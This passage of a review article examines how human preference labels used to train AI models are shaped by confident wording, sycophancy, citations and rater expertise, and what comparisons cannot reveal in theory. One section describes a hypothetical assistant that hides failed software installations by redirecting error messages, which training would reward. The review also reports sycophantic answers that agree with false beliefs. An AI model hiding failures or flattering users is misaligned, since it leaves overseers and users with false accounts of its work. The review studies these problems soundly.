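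Answers that sounded more assertive also got higher quality scores, with a correlation of 0.68, as did more complex answers, with a correlation of 0.53. Confident wording may raise the score, or good answers may come across as confident. These explanations are harder to separate because raters judged how "assertive and persuasive" each answer was, and persuasiveness overlaps with quality.

The hidden instructions to answer assertively or cautiously give better evidence of whether wording affects ratings. Assertive answers scored slightly higher than ordinary ones, and cautious answers scored lowest. But some of the cautious answers deserved low scores because their content was poor. When asked for a sloe gin recipe, one model said it knew nothing about the subject and explained how to make ordinary gin instead.

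### Hedging without a change of content

A later study, *Relying on the Unreliable* (2024), tested the effect of hedging separately from the answer. In it, 25 people saw obscure questions about capital cities and only the opening words of an AI's reply, such as "I think it's". They had to decide whether to rely on the reply or look the answer up later. They relied on emphatically confident openings nearly 90% of the time and looked the answer up about 90% of the time when the opening was hedged. They relied on plain openings such as "The answer is" as often as on emphatic ones. An assistant can therefore lead people to take a false statement as certain just by leaving out the hedge.

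The researchers also searched four preference datasets for hedges and words of emphatic certainty, since people may rely on an answer without preferring it. Hedges appeared in 5.02% of rejected answers and 4.47% of chosen ones. Emphatic certainty was also slightly more common in rejected answers (2.95% against 2.72%). Raters seem to penalize hedges without rewarding emphatic certainty, which fits the low scores of the cautious answers in the experiment by Hosking and colleagues.

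A rater who can't check a claim could reasonably mark down a hedged answer. In the same paper's tests of models from 2023, 32% of hedged answers were correct, against 53% of those expressing certainty. Marking hedges down becomes a problem when the answer is correct and the hedge is honest, or when training removes the hedge and leaves the error. The reward models tested in *One Bias After Another* (2026) all scored a direct wrong answer higher than a hedged one.

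*Referential Uncertainty in Human--AI Collaboration* (2026) reports an experiment that added hedges to only the 36 turns on which an AI partner was wrong. People's acceptance of those turns fell from 59% to 34%, and their estimates of correctness dropped by 17 points on a 100-point scale. Their acceptance of the correct turns, which had no hedges, did not change significantly (79% to 74%). In another version, researchers placed hedges according to the model's own uncertainty. Some fell on correct turns, which people then rated as less likely to be correct.

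A well-placed hedge helps the user, but preference data rewards it only if the rater gives credit for it. A rater who doesn't know which answers are wrong can't tell whether a hedge is well placed.

### Agreeing with a false belief

A false answer can also appeal to users because it confirms what they already think. Researchers call this kind of answer sycophantic, meaning that it agrees with or flatters the user at the expense of accuracy or good advice. *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2023) tested whether people would choose such an answer over a correction.

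Researchers collected 266 misconceptions, about half from existing sources and half generated by GPT-4. In each prompt, a user stated the misconception and asked for a comment. One answer corrected the user and explained why. The other agreed with the user as convincingly as possible. To find this second answer, the researchers generated 4,096 candidates and kept the one that a reward model scored highest. Five crowdworkers compared each pair without internet access.

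People usually chose the correction, but less reliably as the misconceptions got harder. The researchers ranked difficulty by the probability Claude 2 assigned to each misconception being true, so an item that was hard for the model need not be hard for a person. The reward model used to train Claude 2 also made errors. On the hardest misconceptions, it scored the false answer higher than a correction with an explanation 45% of the time. Across all the misconceptions, it scored the false answer higher than a correction without an explanation 95% of the time.

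The crowdworkers did not hold the false belief themselves, so the responses were not flattering them. The experiment measures how well an outsider resists a persuasive falsehood, and Sharma and colleagues expected an outsider to be more reliable than someone who held the belief.

"Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models" examined ordinary preference data for sycophancy. GPT-4 labelled 15,000 pairs of answers from Anthropic's helpfulness data on 23 features, and a regression used those labels to predict which answer people had chosen. Agreement with the user's views was among the strongest predictors, although no single feature changed an answer's chance of being chosen by more than about 6 percentage points. Truthful answers were also more likely to be chosen.

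That analysis did not separate agreement with a true belief from agreement with a false one. *From Preference Data to Personalization* (Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues, 2026) made this distinction in three datasets. A language model labelled whether each user's claim was valid and rated each answer on a seven-step scale from strong challenge to explicit validation. Its labels matched the majority of three human labellers on 92% of 299 test examples.

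In the Anthropic data, raters chose the more agreeable answer in 35.5% of comparisons and the less agreeable one in 24.9%, a gap of 10.6 points. The gap was 8.6 points in Chatbot Arena, a public website where users vote between two answers to their own prompts, and 1.5 points in Community Alignment, a dataset with raters from five countries. When a user's factual claim was valid, the gap rose to over 14 points in both the Anthropic and the Chatbot Arena data, so much of the apparent preference for agreement is a preference for answers that agree with correct claims.

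The results varied much more between datasets for invalid claims about morals and relationships. The more agreeable answer had a 23.4-point advantage in Chatbot Arena, a 3.4-point advantage in the Anthropic data and a slight disadvantage in Community Alignment. One possible explanation is that Chatbot Arena voters had written the prompts themselves, so they had the most reason to enjoy hearing that they were right. But the datasets also differ in their prompts and in the models that answered them.

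### Flattery when the rater is the user

Experiments on flattery also suggest that it matters whose opinion the answer supports. In *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog*, Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues (2025) rewrote answers to 100 opinionated questions so that one version flattered the user and the other did not. Three crowdworkers judged each pair and explained their choices. The majority preferred the flattering version only about half the time, while language-model judges preferred it 75–85% of the time.

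In *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (2025), by contrast, participants rated answers that took the user's side. They gave these sycophantic answers 9% higher quality ratings in both hypothetical and live chats, and said they were 13% more likely to use the model again. The confidence intervals for all these differences exclude zero.

The amount of flattery also seems to matter. In *Sycophancy Through a Five-Level AI Response Validation Framework* (2026), people judged answers to personal and workplace conflicts that ranged from critical to extremely sycophantic. They did not always judge more validation to be better, and in most conditions they found the most flattering answers less warm than moderately supportive ones. Bharadwaj's crowdworkers may have reacted similarly to lines such as "You're absolutely right to ask about exercise!"

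In the most recent experiment, *Mind the Accuracy-Approval Gap*, Naveed and Fain (2026) randomly assigned 200 people to discuss three policy questions with one of four versions of GPT-5.4-mini. The "objective" version was told to put accuracy before agreement, two others were told to be mildly or strongly sycophantic, and a baseline had no such instructions. On five-point scales, participants rated the objective version 0.78 points lower than the baseline for respect, 0.64 lower for satisfaction and 0.52 lower for trust. The two sycophantic versions did not score significantly better than the baseline, perhaps because the baseline was already agreeable.

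The objective version, which people liked least, ended up correct 81.9% of the time on a separate test in which a simulated user argued for a wrong answer. The baseline ended up correct 59.6% of the time and the strongly sycophantic version 8.7%.

But the participants never saw those factual mistakes. They discussed questions with no correct answer, such as whether a four-day working week should become standard. Naveed and Fain point out that their results don't show people knowingly preferring errors, and that participants may have disliked how the objective version disagreed. In a second study, 198 people got feedback from the same versions on emails they had written, and the quality of the final emails did not differ significantly between versions.

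### Length and citations

Length and citations can make an answer look well researched. In a study by Hosking and colleagues, raters gave longer answers higher scores until the answers became repetitive. This may be because longer answers often contain more information. When Bharadwaj and colleagues added padding, jargon or other superficial features to an answer while trying to keep its substance the same, people did not generally prefer the altered version. The average correlation between the added features and people's choices was slightly negative (−0.12).

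Citations can help raters check facts only if the raters open them. *Search Arena* (2025) analyses votes on AI answers that draw on web searches. In a regression, irrelevant citations were associated with almost as large an increase in an answer's chance of winning as citations that supported the claim (coefficients of 0.27 and 0.29, respectively). Citations that contradicted the claim had no significant effect. Voters probably noticed that an answer had sources without reading many of them, although answers with many citations may also have been better in other ways.

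Readers of scientific answers may be pickier about citations. Hou, Daumé and colleagues (2026), in *On the Role of Citations in Preference Data*, found that people judging such answers preferred fewer but more diverse citations. The two results need not conflict, since people voting casually on a website and people comparing scientific answers for a study have different reasons to look at a source.

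### Why raters choose false answers

A rater who chooses a false answer may be unable to tell that it is false, may not have checked, or may know it is false but care more about something else. Each of these problems has a different remedy, and few experiments distinguish between them.

The raters in the study by Sharma and colleagues could not look anything up, so they probably struggled with harder misconceptions because they lacked knowledge. That can't fully explain the results of Hosking and colleagues, whose raters also missed inconsistencies, meaning conflicts between the answer and the request. These raters had both the answer and the request in front of them, yet they reported inconsistencies in only 2.6% of assertive answers, while the researchers reported them in 19.3%.

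Lack of time may be part of the reason. Hosking and colleagues paid £0.60 for each pair of answers that a rater checked for errors, and the median rater earned over £13 an hour. A typical rater therefore spent less than three minutes checking two answers for at least seven kinds of error, which left little time to look up facts.

The evidence that people knowingly choose false answers is the weakest. Factual errors had a low weight in the regression, but the scorers may not have known about them. The 2026 hedging experiment suggests the opposite, because many people stopped accepting a wrong turn once a hedge warned them about it. Hosking and colleagues also asked the people who marked errors for an overall score, and these scores matched the reported errors more closely than scores from people who hadn't looked for errors. Looking for errors may have made people give them more weight. But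 the same person supplied both labels, so a bad first impression could also have led them to report more errors and give a lower score.

It is also unclear how far the older findings apply to current models. Naveed and Fain tested a recent model and found that people still disliked a less agreeable assistant. None of these later experiments repeats Hosking and colleagues' central comparison between the errors a crowd reports and the errors careful checkers find. This is a guess, but the gap between the two may have grown since 2023, because the errors left in a better model's answers are probably harder to spot.

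### An experiment that could separate the explanations

Researchers could show several groups of raters the same pairs of answers, where the more attractive answer in each pair contains a known false claim. With the two earlier explanations of winter, for example, 73 of 100 raters might choose the friendly, wrong one in an ordinary comparison. Of another 100 raters given plenty of time, a reference work and a bonus for finding errors, 50 might choose it. Of a third 100 who read a note explaining which claim is false and why, 20 might still choose it.

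In this invented example, raters made 23 of the original 73 choices because they didn't check, 30 because they couldn't tell even with time and help, and 20 because they cared more about something else. The last number would need some caution, because a few of those raters may have clicked the wrong button, and the note may have led others to give the error more weight than they would have on their own.

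To measure the effect of confident wording as well, researchers would need to vary it independently of the errors. In *Critical or Compliant?* (2025), the researchers did this by randomly giving each explanation a hedged, neutral or confident tone, whether or not it contained an error. They changed the tone by substituting words such as "might" or "definitely". These small substitutions avoid the problem with the cautious sloe gin recipe, where changing the tone also added content. Naveed and Fain likewise want future studies to examine accuracy, agreement and conversational style within the same interaction.

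A developer could use the results to decide what to pay for. Giving raters time and a bonus would be enough to change the 23 choices that came from not checking. Hiring experts might change those 23 and the other 30 as well, because an astronomer already knows about the tilt of the Earth's axis. Hiring experts would do little about the 20 raters who knew the friendly answer was wrong and chose it anyway. For those raters, the developer would have to change the instructions or score accuracy separately.

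## How expert raters compare with lay raters

An astronomer would spot the mistake in the friendly explanation of winter, but it is hard to test how much expertise improves ratings, because experts usually work under better conditions as well. The lay raters in the study by Hosking and colleagues typically spent under three minutes on a pair of short answers. In *Deep Research, Shallow Evaluation*, Hwang, Naik and colleagues (2026) paid five raters with advanced degrees an average of $31 an hour to rank AI-written research reports, and ranking three reports took them 45–50 minutes. If raters like these catch more errors, the reason may be their knowledge, but they may also have had more time to read, more practice at rating or permission to look things up.

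### Training in rating without knowledge of the subject

An appendix to *Reward-Robust RLHF in LLMs* (Yan, Lou and colleagues, 2024) describes an often-quoted comparison of "experts" with the public, which is mostly about training in the rating task. The two groups judged the same 209 pairs of answers from a model made by the Chinese company Baichuan, on topics including general knowledge, logic, tables and mathematics. For each pair, they marked one answer as better or called the two equal.

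One group of raters came from the general public. Yan and colleagues call the other group "domain experts" in the main text and describe them in the appendix as highly educated internal raters who had gone through several rounds of annotation training. They do not say that these raters knew more mathematics than anyone else.

The two groups gave the same label to 70% of the pairs and opposite labels to 4.5%. On the remaining quarter, one group saw a tie and the other picked a winner. When Yan and colleagues counted only pairs with a winner, agreement rose to 77% and opposite labels to 6.5%. These figures don't add up to 100%, so the researchers apparently kept some pairs that one group had called a tie. On these figures, training and education rarely reversed a choice. Both groups may still have missed the same mistakes, and Yan and colleagues don't report checking the answers, even for the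 mathematical questions, where that would have been easiest.

On 85 examples that project staff had picked mainly because the two groups disagreed, GPT-4 agreed with the trained raters 64% of the time and with the public 44% of the time. These figures don't show that the trained raters were right more often, because GPT-4 is another rater and can also be wrong. It may favor the same layouts as the trained raters or make the same mistakes. In the experiment by Bharadwaj and colleagues, flattery swayed language-model judges much more easily than it swayed people.

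The main text also compares the 64% with the 70% and concludes that AI raters match the experts less well than human raters do. That comparison isn't fair, because one figure comes from the full set and the other from examples that staff chose for being contentious. Yan and colleagues also report that the trained group differed from both the public and GPT-4 in 9% of the 85 cases. Taken literally, the three percentages imply that the two human groups agreed on at least 62% of the examples. That is a lot for a sample chosen for disagreement, so it's unclear how staff selected the examples.

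### What clinically trained raters notice

A study of emotional support offers a better test of subject knowledge. In *What Users Cannot See*, Chi, Ganesan and colleagues (2026) had GPT-5.6 answer Reddit posts by people who were venting or asking for advice. The model answered each post once with no special instructions, once as a close friend, and once as a licensed therapist. Raters then looked for nine behaviours, grouped into soothing the user, offering another way to see the situation, and endorsing the user's own view.

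Suppose a user writes that a friend cancelled dinner because the friend no longer cares about them. An assistant could reply "That must have hurt", which soothes the user, or "She clearly doesn't value you", which endorses a guess about the friend's motives. Both replies sound kind, but Chi and colleagues worry that endorsement can strengthen a distressing interpretation that may be wrong. Endorsement isn't always a mistake, since the friend may really have behaved badly.

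Two trained raters from a university counselling programme coded 60 answers. Ninety-four American adults coded the same answers and 30 others, with about three people per answer, using a version of the form adapted for lay people. Both trained raters marked endorsement in 30 instances, and the majority of lay raters marked it in 18 of those (60%, with a confidence interval of 42–75%). Where the trained raters agreed that reframing or soothing was present, the lay majority marked 67% of the instances of reframing and 86% of those of soothing. The lay majority also marked soothing in 41% of the cases where both trained raters had found none.

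Even with instructions on the form about what to look for, lay raters overlooked two in five of the clear cases of endorsement. This is good evidence that clinical training helps raters notice endorsement, but the size of the benefit is uncertain. The trained raters caught all 30 cases by definition, because their agreement determined which cases counted. A fairer comparison would use a third trained rater, who could catch well under 30, since the first two had a weighted kappa of only 0.40 on endorsement, against 0.80 on soothing and 0.69 on reframing. The trained raters also coded 60 answers each, while each lay participant saw three, so some of their advantage may come from practice.

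On a scale from 0 to 4, the lay raters gave the three versions similar average scores for helpfulness: 2.73 for the plain version, 2.87 for the friend version and 2.78 for the therapist version. Across all of the roughly 9,000 answers, the friend version endorsed more and reframed less than the therapist version. Training on these helpfulness ratings would therefore provide almost no signal against endorsement.

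Lay raters may have given similar scores because the answers were similar. The gap in endorsement between friend and therapist was about 0.3 standard deviations, which might not change a rater's overall score even if they noticed it. Chi and colleagues report no helpfulness ratings from the trained raters, so we don't know whether clinical training would have changed which answer raters preferred.

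### Lay readers of medical answers and programmers reading code advice

In *People over trust AI-generated medical responses*, Shekar, Pataranutaporn and colleagues (2024) had GPT-3 answer 150 questions from HealthTap, a website where doctors answer patients. Four physicians graded the AI answers for accuracy. In one experiment, 96 lay participants then judged a mixture of AI and doctors' answers without knowing who had written them. They called 95% of the high-accuracy AI answers valid, compared with 87% of the low-accuracy AI answers and 81% of the doctors' answers.

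Lay readers thus accepted most of the answers that physicians had doubts about. But "low accuracy" was a broad category that included any answer whose accuracy three physicians marked as "maybe" and the fourth as "yes". Participants also found the doctors' answers harder to understand, and some were hurried forum posts with typing errors, so the low score of the doctors' answers may have little to do with their medical content.

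The physicians had their own bias, against answers they knew came from AI. Three of the four who graded the AI answers also graded the doctors' answers, knowing which were which, and rated the AI answers significantly lower for accuracy, strength and completeness. Other physicians, who did not know the source, found no significant difference. Using different physicians in the two conditions weakens the comparison. Still, the physicians who rated the AI answers lower also seem to have sorted them into high and low accuracy, so some "low-accuracy" answers may have been more accurate than their label suggests.

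People who know a field can still miss errors in it. In *Is Stack Overflow Obsolete?*, Kabir, Kou and Udo-Imeh (2023) checked ChatGPT's answers to 517 programming questions and found incorrect information in 52% of them. Programmers in their user study overlooked the misinformation 39% of the time. They preferred ChatGPT's answers 35% of the time, because the answers were comprehensive and well written. The study did not include non-programmers, so it doesn't measure how much more often lay raters would have missed the misinformation.

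Both studies used models from 2023 or earlier, and current models make fewer of these mistakes. Later studies with professionals used stronger models, but most had no lay group for comparison.

### How far professionals agree

OpenAI ran two large projects with expert graders in 2025. In *GDPval* (Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues, 2025), which covered 44 occupations, professionals compared work by AI models with work by human experts on tasks from their own occupation. Each comparison took over an hour on average. In HealthBench, a test of medical answers, physicians decided whether an answer met a written criterion. Borgohain and Mariathas reanalysed 60,896 of those decisions in *Decomposing Physician Disagreement in HealthBench* (2026).

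| Raters | What they judged | Agreement rate | Ties |
|---|---|---|---|
| Professionals from 44 occupations (Patwardhan and colleagues) | Whether the model's or the person's work was better | 70.8% | Half credit if only one rater marked a tie |
| 186 physicians (Borgohain and Mariathas) | Whether an answer met a criterion | about 78% | No ties |
| Five raters with advanced degrees (Hwang and colleagues) | Which research report was better | 55.0% | No credit if only one rater marked a tie |

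The professionals' 70.8% agreement is slightly below the 73% that Ouyang and colleagues reported for InstructGPT's contractors. Two raters tossing coins would score 50% under the GDPval formula, so the professionals' weighted kappa is at most about 0.42.

Chance agreement inflates the physicians' figure. The physicians judged the criterion met 77% of the time, so they would have agreed on about 65% of cases by chance, which leaves a kappa of roughly 0.38. Borgohain and Mariathas also quote the original HealthBench paper's range of 55–75% for agreement between physicians, but they do not explain why the raw data give a higher average. The original figures may come from a stricter measure.

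Ties account for much of the low agreement that Hwang and colleagues report. They say agreement rises from 55.0% to 82.9% if cases where one rater calls a tie and the other picks a winner earn half credit, but half credit could raise it to 77.5% at most. The 82.9% figure makes sense if these cases earned full credit. The raters would then have picked opposite winners about 17% of the time, and half credit would give about 69% agreement, close to the GDPval result.

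Professionals may disagree with each other and still miss fewer errors than lay raters. For example, two astronomers can agree that the friendly explanation of winter is wrong but disagree about which of two correct explanations is clearer. Agreement also depends on what raters compare. Hwang and colleagues found more agreement when they kept only three systems of clearly different quality, and the GDPval graders agreed most about weaker models, whose work was easier to tell from a person's.

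### What professionals disagree about

Experts disagree partly because they value different qualities. Hwang and colleagues compared each expert's rankings of reports with their scores for separate qualities. One expert's preferences mostly followed how relevant and complete a report was, while another cared more about whether citations supported the claims.

Experts also disagree more when information is missing. On HealthBench, the odds that physicians disagreed were more than twice as high when a question lacked context or was ambiguously worded, but they disagreed no more often than usual when the medicine itself was uncertain. This suggests that clearer questions would reduce disagreement, although Borgohain and Mariathas estimate that missing information explains only about 3% of the variation in disagreement.

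Differences in leniency between physicians account for only 2.4% of the variation in verdicts, and the choice of criterion accounts for 15.8%. The other 81.8% depends on the particular case or on chance. Because each physician graded a case only once, this remainder can't be separated into considered differences of opinion and mistakes. Crowdworkers' labels also mix the two.

Professionals may also give considerable weight to appearance. Claude Opus 4.1 did best of the 2025 models that Patwardhan and colleagues tested, with graders judging 47.6% of its work at least as good as the human expert's. It stood out for document formatting and slide layout, whereas GPT-5 stood out for accuracy, including correct calculations. This does not show that professionals knowingly chose errors, because a slide deck should look good and the two models differ in other ways. But accuracy was evidently not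 the deciding factor, even when an expert spent an hour grading.

### Knowing the field and knowing the question

Raters with the same degree may know very different amounts about a given question. Hwang and colleagues had four computer scientists pick questions in or near their own area from an existing list. All five experts in the study also wrote new questions on topics they knew intimately, often from their own research. The researchers called the raters near-experts on the first set and deep experts on the second, and compared both with an AI judge.

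The AI judge's overall score matched the near-experts' preferences on 65.0% of 60 pairs and the deep experts' on 57.3% of 75 pairs. Hwang and colleagues conclude that an AI judge can stand in for a near-expert but not for a deep expert. With samples this small, the difference could easily be due to chance. The questions, the set of raters and one of the AI systems also changed between the two conditions.

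A follow-up asked deep experts and near-experts to reconsider cases where the AI judge had disagreed with them about which passages were relevant. After reading the judge's reasons, both groups held firmly to their own verdict only 15–17% of the time. Near-experts switched to the judge's view more often, while deep experts tended to call the difference a matter of opinion. A rater who defers to an AI's explanation is a weak check on that AI. However, the deep experts had written the questions, so they may have switched less often because they knew what they had meant to ask.

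In the same study, even deep experts' overall choices revealed little about how they judged particular qualities. They preferred the report that the AI judge scored higher for coverage in only 25.3% of pairs. When they rated coverage directly, they agreed with the judge in 60.0%. This contrast may exaggerate the problem, since overall preference matched the coverage score 47.3% of the time in a larger sample of 600 pairs with randomly assigned questions. Still, a developer who wants an expert's opinion on one quality should ask about it directly.

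Borgohain and Mariathas looked for a similar effect among physicians and found no sign that they disagreed more or less often when working within their own specialty. The researchers had to guess each physician's specialty from the cases that physician had graded, and they warn that this makes the test too weak to rule out an effect.

### Whom laboratories hire

InstructGPT's contractors were generally supposed to skip questions outside their expertise, but by 2025 OpenAI was recruiting specialists for its evaluations, including 262 physicians for HealthBench and professionals from 44 occupations for GDPval. GDPval's task writers needed at least four years in their occupation and averaged 14. They also had to pass a video interview, a background check and a quiz, and OpenAI accepted fewer than 10% of applicants. The only qualification Patwardhan and colleagues specify for the graders is that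 they came from the relevant occupation.

Both projects measure what finished models can do. They show that one laboratory has moved towards using specialists in its evaluations, but not who compares answers for training, at OpenAI or anywhere else.

Cost may limit how widely expert raters can be used. Each model in GDPval needed nine comparisons on each of 220 tasks, or 1,980 in all. Each comparison took over an hour, so grading one model took about 2,000 hours of professional time. OpenAI also built an automated grader to imitate the professionals. It agreed with them 65.7% of the time, about five percentage points less often than they agreed with each other. Patwardhan and colleagues still recommend human experts.

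### Expert and lay labels on the same pairs

Experts' clearest measured advantage is in noticing a specific, subtle behaviour, as the counselling raters did. The evidence does not show that experts agree with each other more on overall preferences, or that matching raters' specialties more closely to the questions helps. In law and programming, none of these studies had lay and professional raters judge the same answers. In medicine, Shekar and colleagues come closest to a direct comparison, but their physicians graded accuracy while their lay participants judged validity and trustworthiness. None of the comparisons between lay and trained raters varied knowledge while keeping practice, time, pay and access to reference works the same.

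MultiPref could fill part of this gap. Each pair of answers has four labels, two from experts with a graduate degree in the relevant subject and two from ordinary crowdworkers (Kaufmann, Keim and colleagues, 2025, *ResponseRank*). Raters also marked which answer was more truthful, separately from which was more helpful. But *ResponseRank* uses agreement among all four raters as a sign of how strong a preference is, and Zhang and colleagues also pooled all four labels.

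Analyzing the expert and crowdworker labels separately would show whether two experts agree more often than two crowdworkers, and whether the groups differ more about truthfulness than about helpfulness. The most informative pairs would be those where both experts chose one answer and both crowdworkers chose the other. Someone would then have to fact-check those answers, because the labels alone cannot show whether the experts caught an error or just preferred a different style.

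## What comparisons cannot determine in theory

Better raters and more labels would answer many questions that audits and experiments leave open. But there are some facts a developer cannot learn from any number of comparisons, because two quite different situations can produce exactly the same labels. Theorists can prove where this happens under stated assumptions. Most of their proofs concern worst cases, so they show what can go wrong with preference data but not how often.

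### Scores without a zero point

Because the Bradley-Terry model uses only the difference between two scores, a developer can't tell from a comparison whether either answer is any good.

Suppose raters compare two false explanations of winter: that the Earth is farther from the sun, and that the sun burns less fuel. If 73% prefer the first, the fitted gap between their scores is 0.99, the same as when the alternative was the correct explanation. Scores of 3 and 2.01 fit these labels perfectly, and so do scores of −3 and −3.99.

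Even unlimited comparison data would not determine the absolute scores of answers. *When Your AIs Deceive You* (Lang, Foote and colleagues, 2024) restates an earlier proof that exact knowledge of how often raters choose each answer over every other fixes the scores only up to a constant. The proof assumes the best case, in which raters share one set of values and see everything. A developer can pick the best of several answers without knowing the constant, but needs it to judge whether the best one is good enough to show to a user.

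A developer can create a reference point by including the reply "I don't know" in the comparisons. Raters consider any answer that scores lower to be worse than no answer. But raters who believe a false explanation of winter will still rank it above "I don't know".

### Errors that most raters miss

Let d be the chance that a rater notices an error. In an invented example, raters who notice it choose the true answer 95% of the time, and raters who miss it choose the true answer only 35% of the time, because the false one is friendlier. The true answer's share of the votes is then

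0.95d + 0.35(1 − d) = 0.35 + 0.6d

The true answer gets most of the votes only if more than a quarter of raters notice the error in the other answer. If one rater in five notices it, the true answer gets 47%.

If each rater independently has a 53% chance of picking the false answer, the chance that the majority picks it rises to about 85% with 301 raters and about 97% with 1,001. Condorcet's jury theorem is better known for the opposite case, in which a large jury is nearly always right because each juror is right more often than not. Training can also widen the 53–47 split. If the two answers start out equally likely and the KL penalty is 0.1, a model that exactly optimizes the training objective gives the false answer about 77% of the time.

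This result depends heavily on the 35% assumption. If raters who missed the error chose at random, the true answer would get 0.5 + 0.45d of the votes and would win even if very few raters noticed the error. Shared blind spots therefore lead raters to prefer the false answer when it appeals to them for another reason, such as the friendly tone in this example or the confident wording in the rating experiments.

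A developer can't calculate d from the 47% alone. The same figure would appear if every rater noticed the error and 53% preferred the friendlier answer anyway. The labels give one number, but the formula has three unknowns: how many raters notice the error, what they choose if they do, and what they choose if they don't.

A few experts could change the result. If one rater in ten had a 90% chance of noticing the error and the rest still had a 20% chance, the true answer would win with 51%.

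### Raters who see only part of the work

An expert can't notice an error that never appears on the screen. Lang and colleagues study this problem, which matters most when an assistant takes actions as well as writing answers. Their example is an assistant that installs software by typing commands and can redirect error messages so that the user never sees them. A user who sees a log without errors doesn't know whether the installation worked or the assistant hid a failure.

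An example with invented numbers illustrates what training would reward. Suppose a working installation is worth 1, a failure that the assistant reports is worth 0, and a hidden failure is worth −1, because the user discovers it later at a worse moment. The installation works half the time. A rater who sees a short, clean log thinks there is an 80% chance that it worked, so the rater values the outcome at 0.8 − 0.2 = 0.6. The assistant can also print a long log that proves success, but reading it takes time, which lowers the value to the user by 0.2.

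| Assistant's habit | Average value as it looks to the rater | True average value |
|---|---|---|
| Reports failures, prints a short log | 0.3 | 0.5 |
| Reports failures, prints a long log as proof | 0.4 | 0.4 |
| Hides failures | 0.6 | 0 |

The rater's ranking is the reverse of the true one. Lang and colleagues call the assistant's behaviour in the last row deceptive inflation, because it makes the work look better than it is. They call the long log overjustification, because the assistant gives up real value to make a good impression. They prove that if RLHF with unlimited comparisons settles on a policy that isn't the best available, that policy must show at least one of these faults.

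The proof assumes that what happened determines what the rater sees. It also assumes that the rater has stable values and chooses by the Bradley-Terry formula, using their best guess about what they can't see. Lang and colleagues regard their model as optimistic because real raters are less orderly.

A rater who knew how the third assistant behaves would not be fooled by a clean log from it. They would value the log at 0, since half of that assistant's clean logs hide a failure. Lang and colleagues prove a general version of this but consider it unrealistic, because the rater would need to know exactly how the assistant behaves.

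Developers could instead try to correct for what raters believe. If a developer knew those beliefs exactly, the labels would sometimes be enough to recover the true values, but in other cases several sets of values would still fit all the labels. A model trained on the wrong set could perform arbitrarily badly. Showing raters the full log, or running the installed software, avoids the problem more directly.

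Raters may also base their choices on guesses about what the model will be able to do after training. Dandekar, Deshmukh and colleagues (2025), in *A Descriptive and Normative Theory of Human Beliefs in RLHF*, give the example of a car that can take a short road along a cliff or a longer, safer one. The short road is better for a skilled driver and much worse for a clumsy one, but a label for the short road doesn't record which kind of driver the rater had in mind. In the paper's experiment, changing people's beliefs about the agent's abilities changed their preferences.

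### How much someone prefers an answer

Comparisons lose information even when raters see everything and make no mistakes. In an invented case, 60% of users value answer A at 1 and answer B at 0.9, while the other 40% value A at 0 and B at 0.9. If everyone chooses the answer they value more, A wins by 60 to 40. But B is worth 0.9 on average and A only 0.6. The majority only slightly prefers A, and a single vote doesn't record how strong a preference is.

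In *Distributional Preference Learning*, Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023) describe a hypothetical company that trains a college-admissions chatbot on feedback from its customers, most of whom come from richer families. These richer customers would rather not read about the Pell Grant, an American grant for students from low-income families, so the chatbot learns to mention it less. This saves most users a little time, but poorer students miss information they need to pay for college.

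The reward model in this example does not receive the user's income as input. Siththaranjan and colleagues call anything that affects a label but is missing from the reward model's input *hidden context*. Hidden context includes the rater's identity, passing moods, and the instructions the rater followed. They prove that no method can always recover each answer's average value from comparisons with hidden context, even with unlimited data.

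That proof assumes that people always choose the answer they value more. If they sometimes choose the other one, comparisons carry some information about how strong their preferences are. Suppose each user chooses A with probability σ(k × (value of A − value of B)), where a larger k means more consistent choices. With k at 5, the 60% of users who slightly prefer A choose it only 62% of the time, while those who strongly prefer B choose B 99% of the time. A then gets just 38% of the votes and B wins, as it should. A wins only if k is above about 16. The inconsistency that researchers usually treat as noise is useful here because it shows that the majority's preference is weak.

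The same loss can occur with a single rater who is perfectly consistent. Zhao, Dai and Awasthi (2025), in *The Limits of Preference Data for Post-Training*, treat the questions, not the raters, as voters. Suppose A is now a quick way of answering research questions and B is a careful way, with checking and backtracking. The quick way is slightly better on the 60% of questions that are easy, because it wastes no time, but it fails on the other 40%. If the model can't tell in advance which questions are hard, it has to use one approach for all of them, and the comparisons favour the quick one.

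Zhao and colleagues prove that for any pretrained model and any method of learning from comparisons, there is some set of values under which the trained model falls short of the best achievable one by a factor that grows at least with the square root of the number of strategies it can choose from. This holds even with unlimited, error-free labels, but it is a result about the least favourable values, and it depends on the model being unable to recognise which questions need care. They recommend collecting human scores as well as comparisons. Developers who already know that checking is valuable could also tell raters not to penalise it.

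### How training combines votes

When there are only two answers, the reward model gives the majority's choice the higher score. Siththaranjan and colleagues prove that with three or more, it ranks answers by Borda count, a voting rule that scores each answer by its average chance of winning against the others. The result assumes unlimited data, equal sampling of all pairs and, as *Axioms for AI Alignment from Human Feedback* (2024) notes, a reward model that can give any score to any answer.

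*Jackpot! Alignment as a Maximal Lottery* (2025) illustrates the rule with five people choosing a colour. Two rank red first, then green, then blue. Three rank blue first, then red, then green. If every person compares every pair, red wins 7 comparisons, blue 6 and green 2. Red therefore gets the highest score even though three of the five people like blue best.

The paper treats this as a failure, but red may well be the better choice. Everyone ranks it first or second, while two people rank blue last. The rankings alone can't determine which is better, because they don't show how much those two people dislike blue.

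*The Representation-Rationalizability Tradeoff in Reward Learning* (2026) reports a proof that RLHF respects the majority if a single person labels each comparison, as was usual in InstructGPT. The "majority" for each pair is then that one person, so the proof does not guarantee that the model follows the majority of users.

Borda counts also give little weight to extreme feelings. This hurts the students who need the Pell Grant, but Siththaranjan and colleagues point out that it could be dangerous to let the people with the most extreme preferences decide. They also show that the reward model does rank answers by their average value if hidden context adds the same kind of random variation to the value of every answer, independently for each one. Ordinary carelessness might add variation of this kind, but income in the Pell Grant example does not, because it affects one kind of answer much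 more than the others.

Siththaranjan and colleagues used real data to test the effect of hidden instructions. In Anthropic's dataset, some raters chose the more helpful answer and others the less harmful one, but a reward model trained on both sets isn't told which instruction applied. The researchers gave three reward models pairs of answers to jailbreaks (prompts designed to trick an assistant into giving harmful help). The model trained only on harmlessness labels scored the harmful answer higher 3.7% of the time, the one trained only on helpfulness labels 52.4%, and the one trained on both 25.1%.

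The researchers then trained a reward model to produce a range of possible scores for each answer instead of a single score. When they judged answers by the low end of the range, the preference for harmful answers fell to 13.4%, and accuracy on helpfulness fell by about two percentage points. A wide range was a sign that raters had used conflicting standards, but the researchers could not determine from it which standard was right.

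### Wavering raters and firm camps

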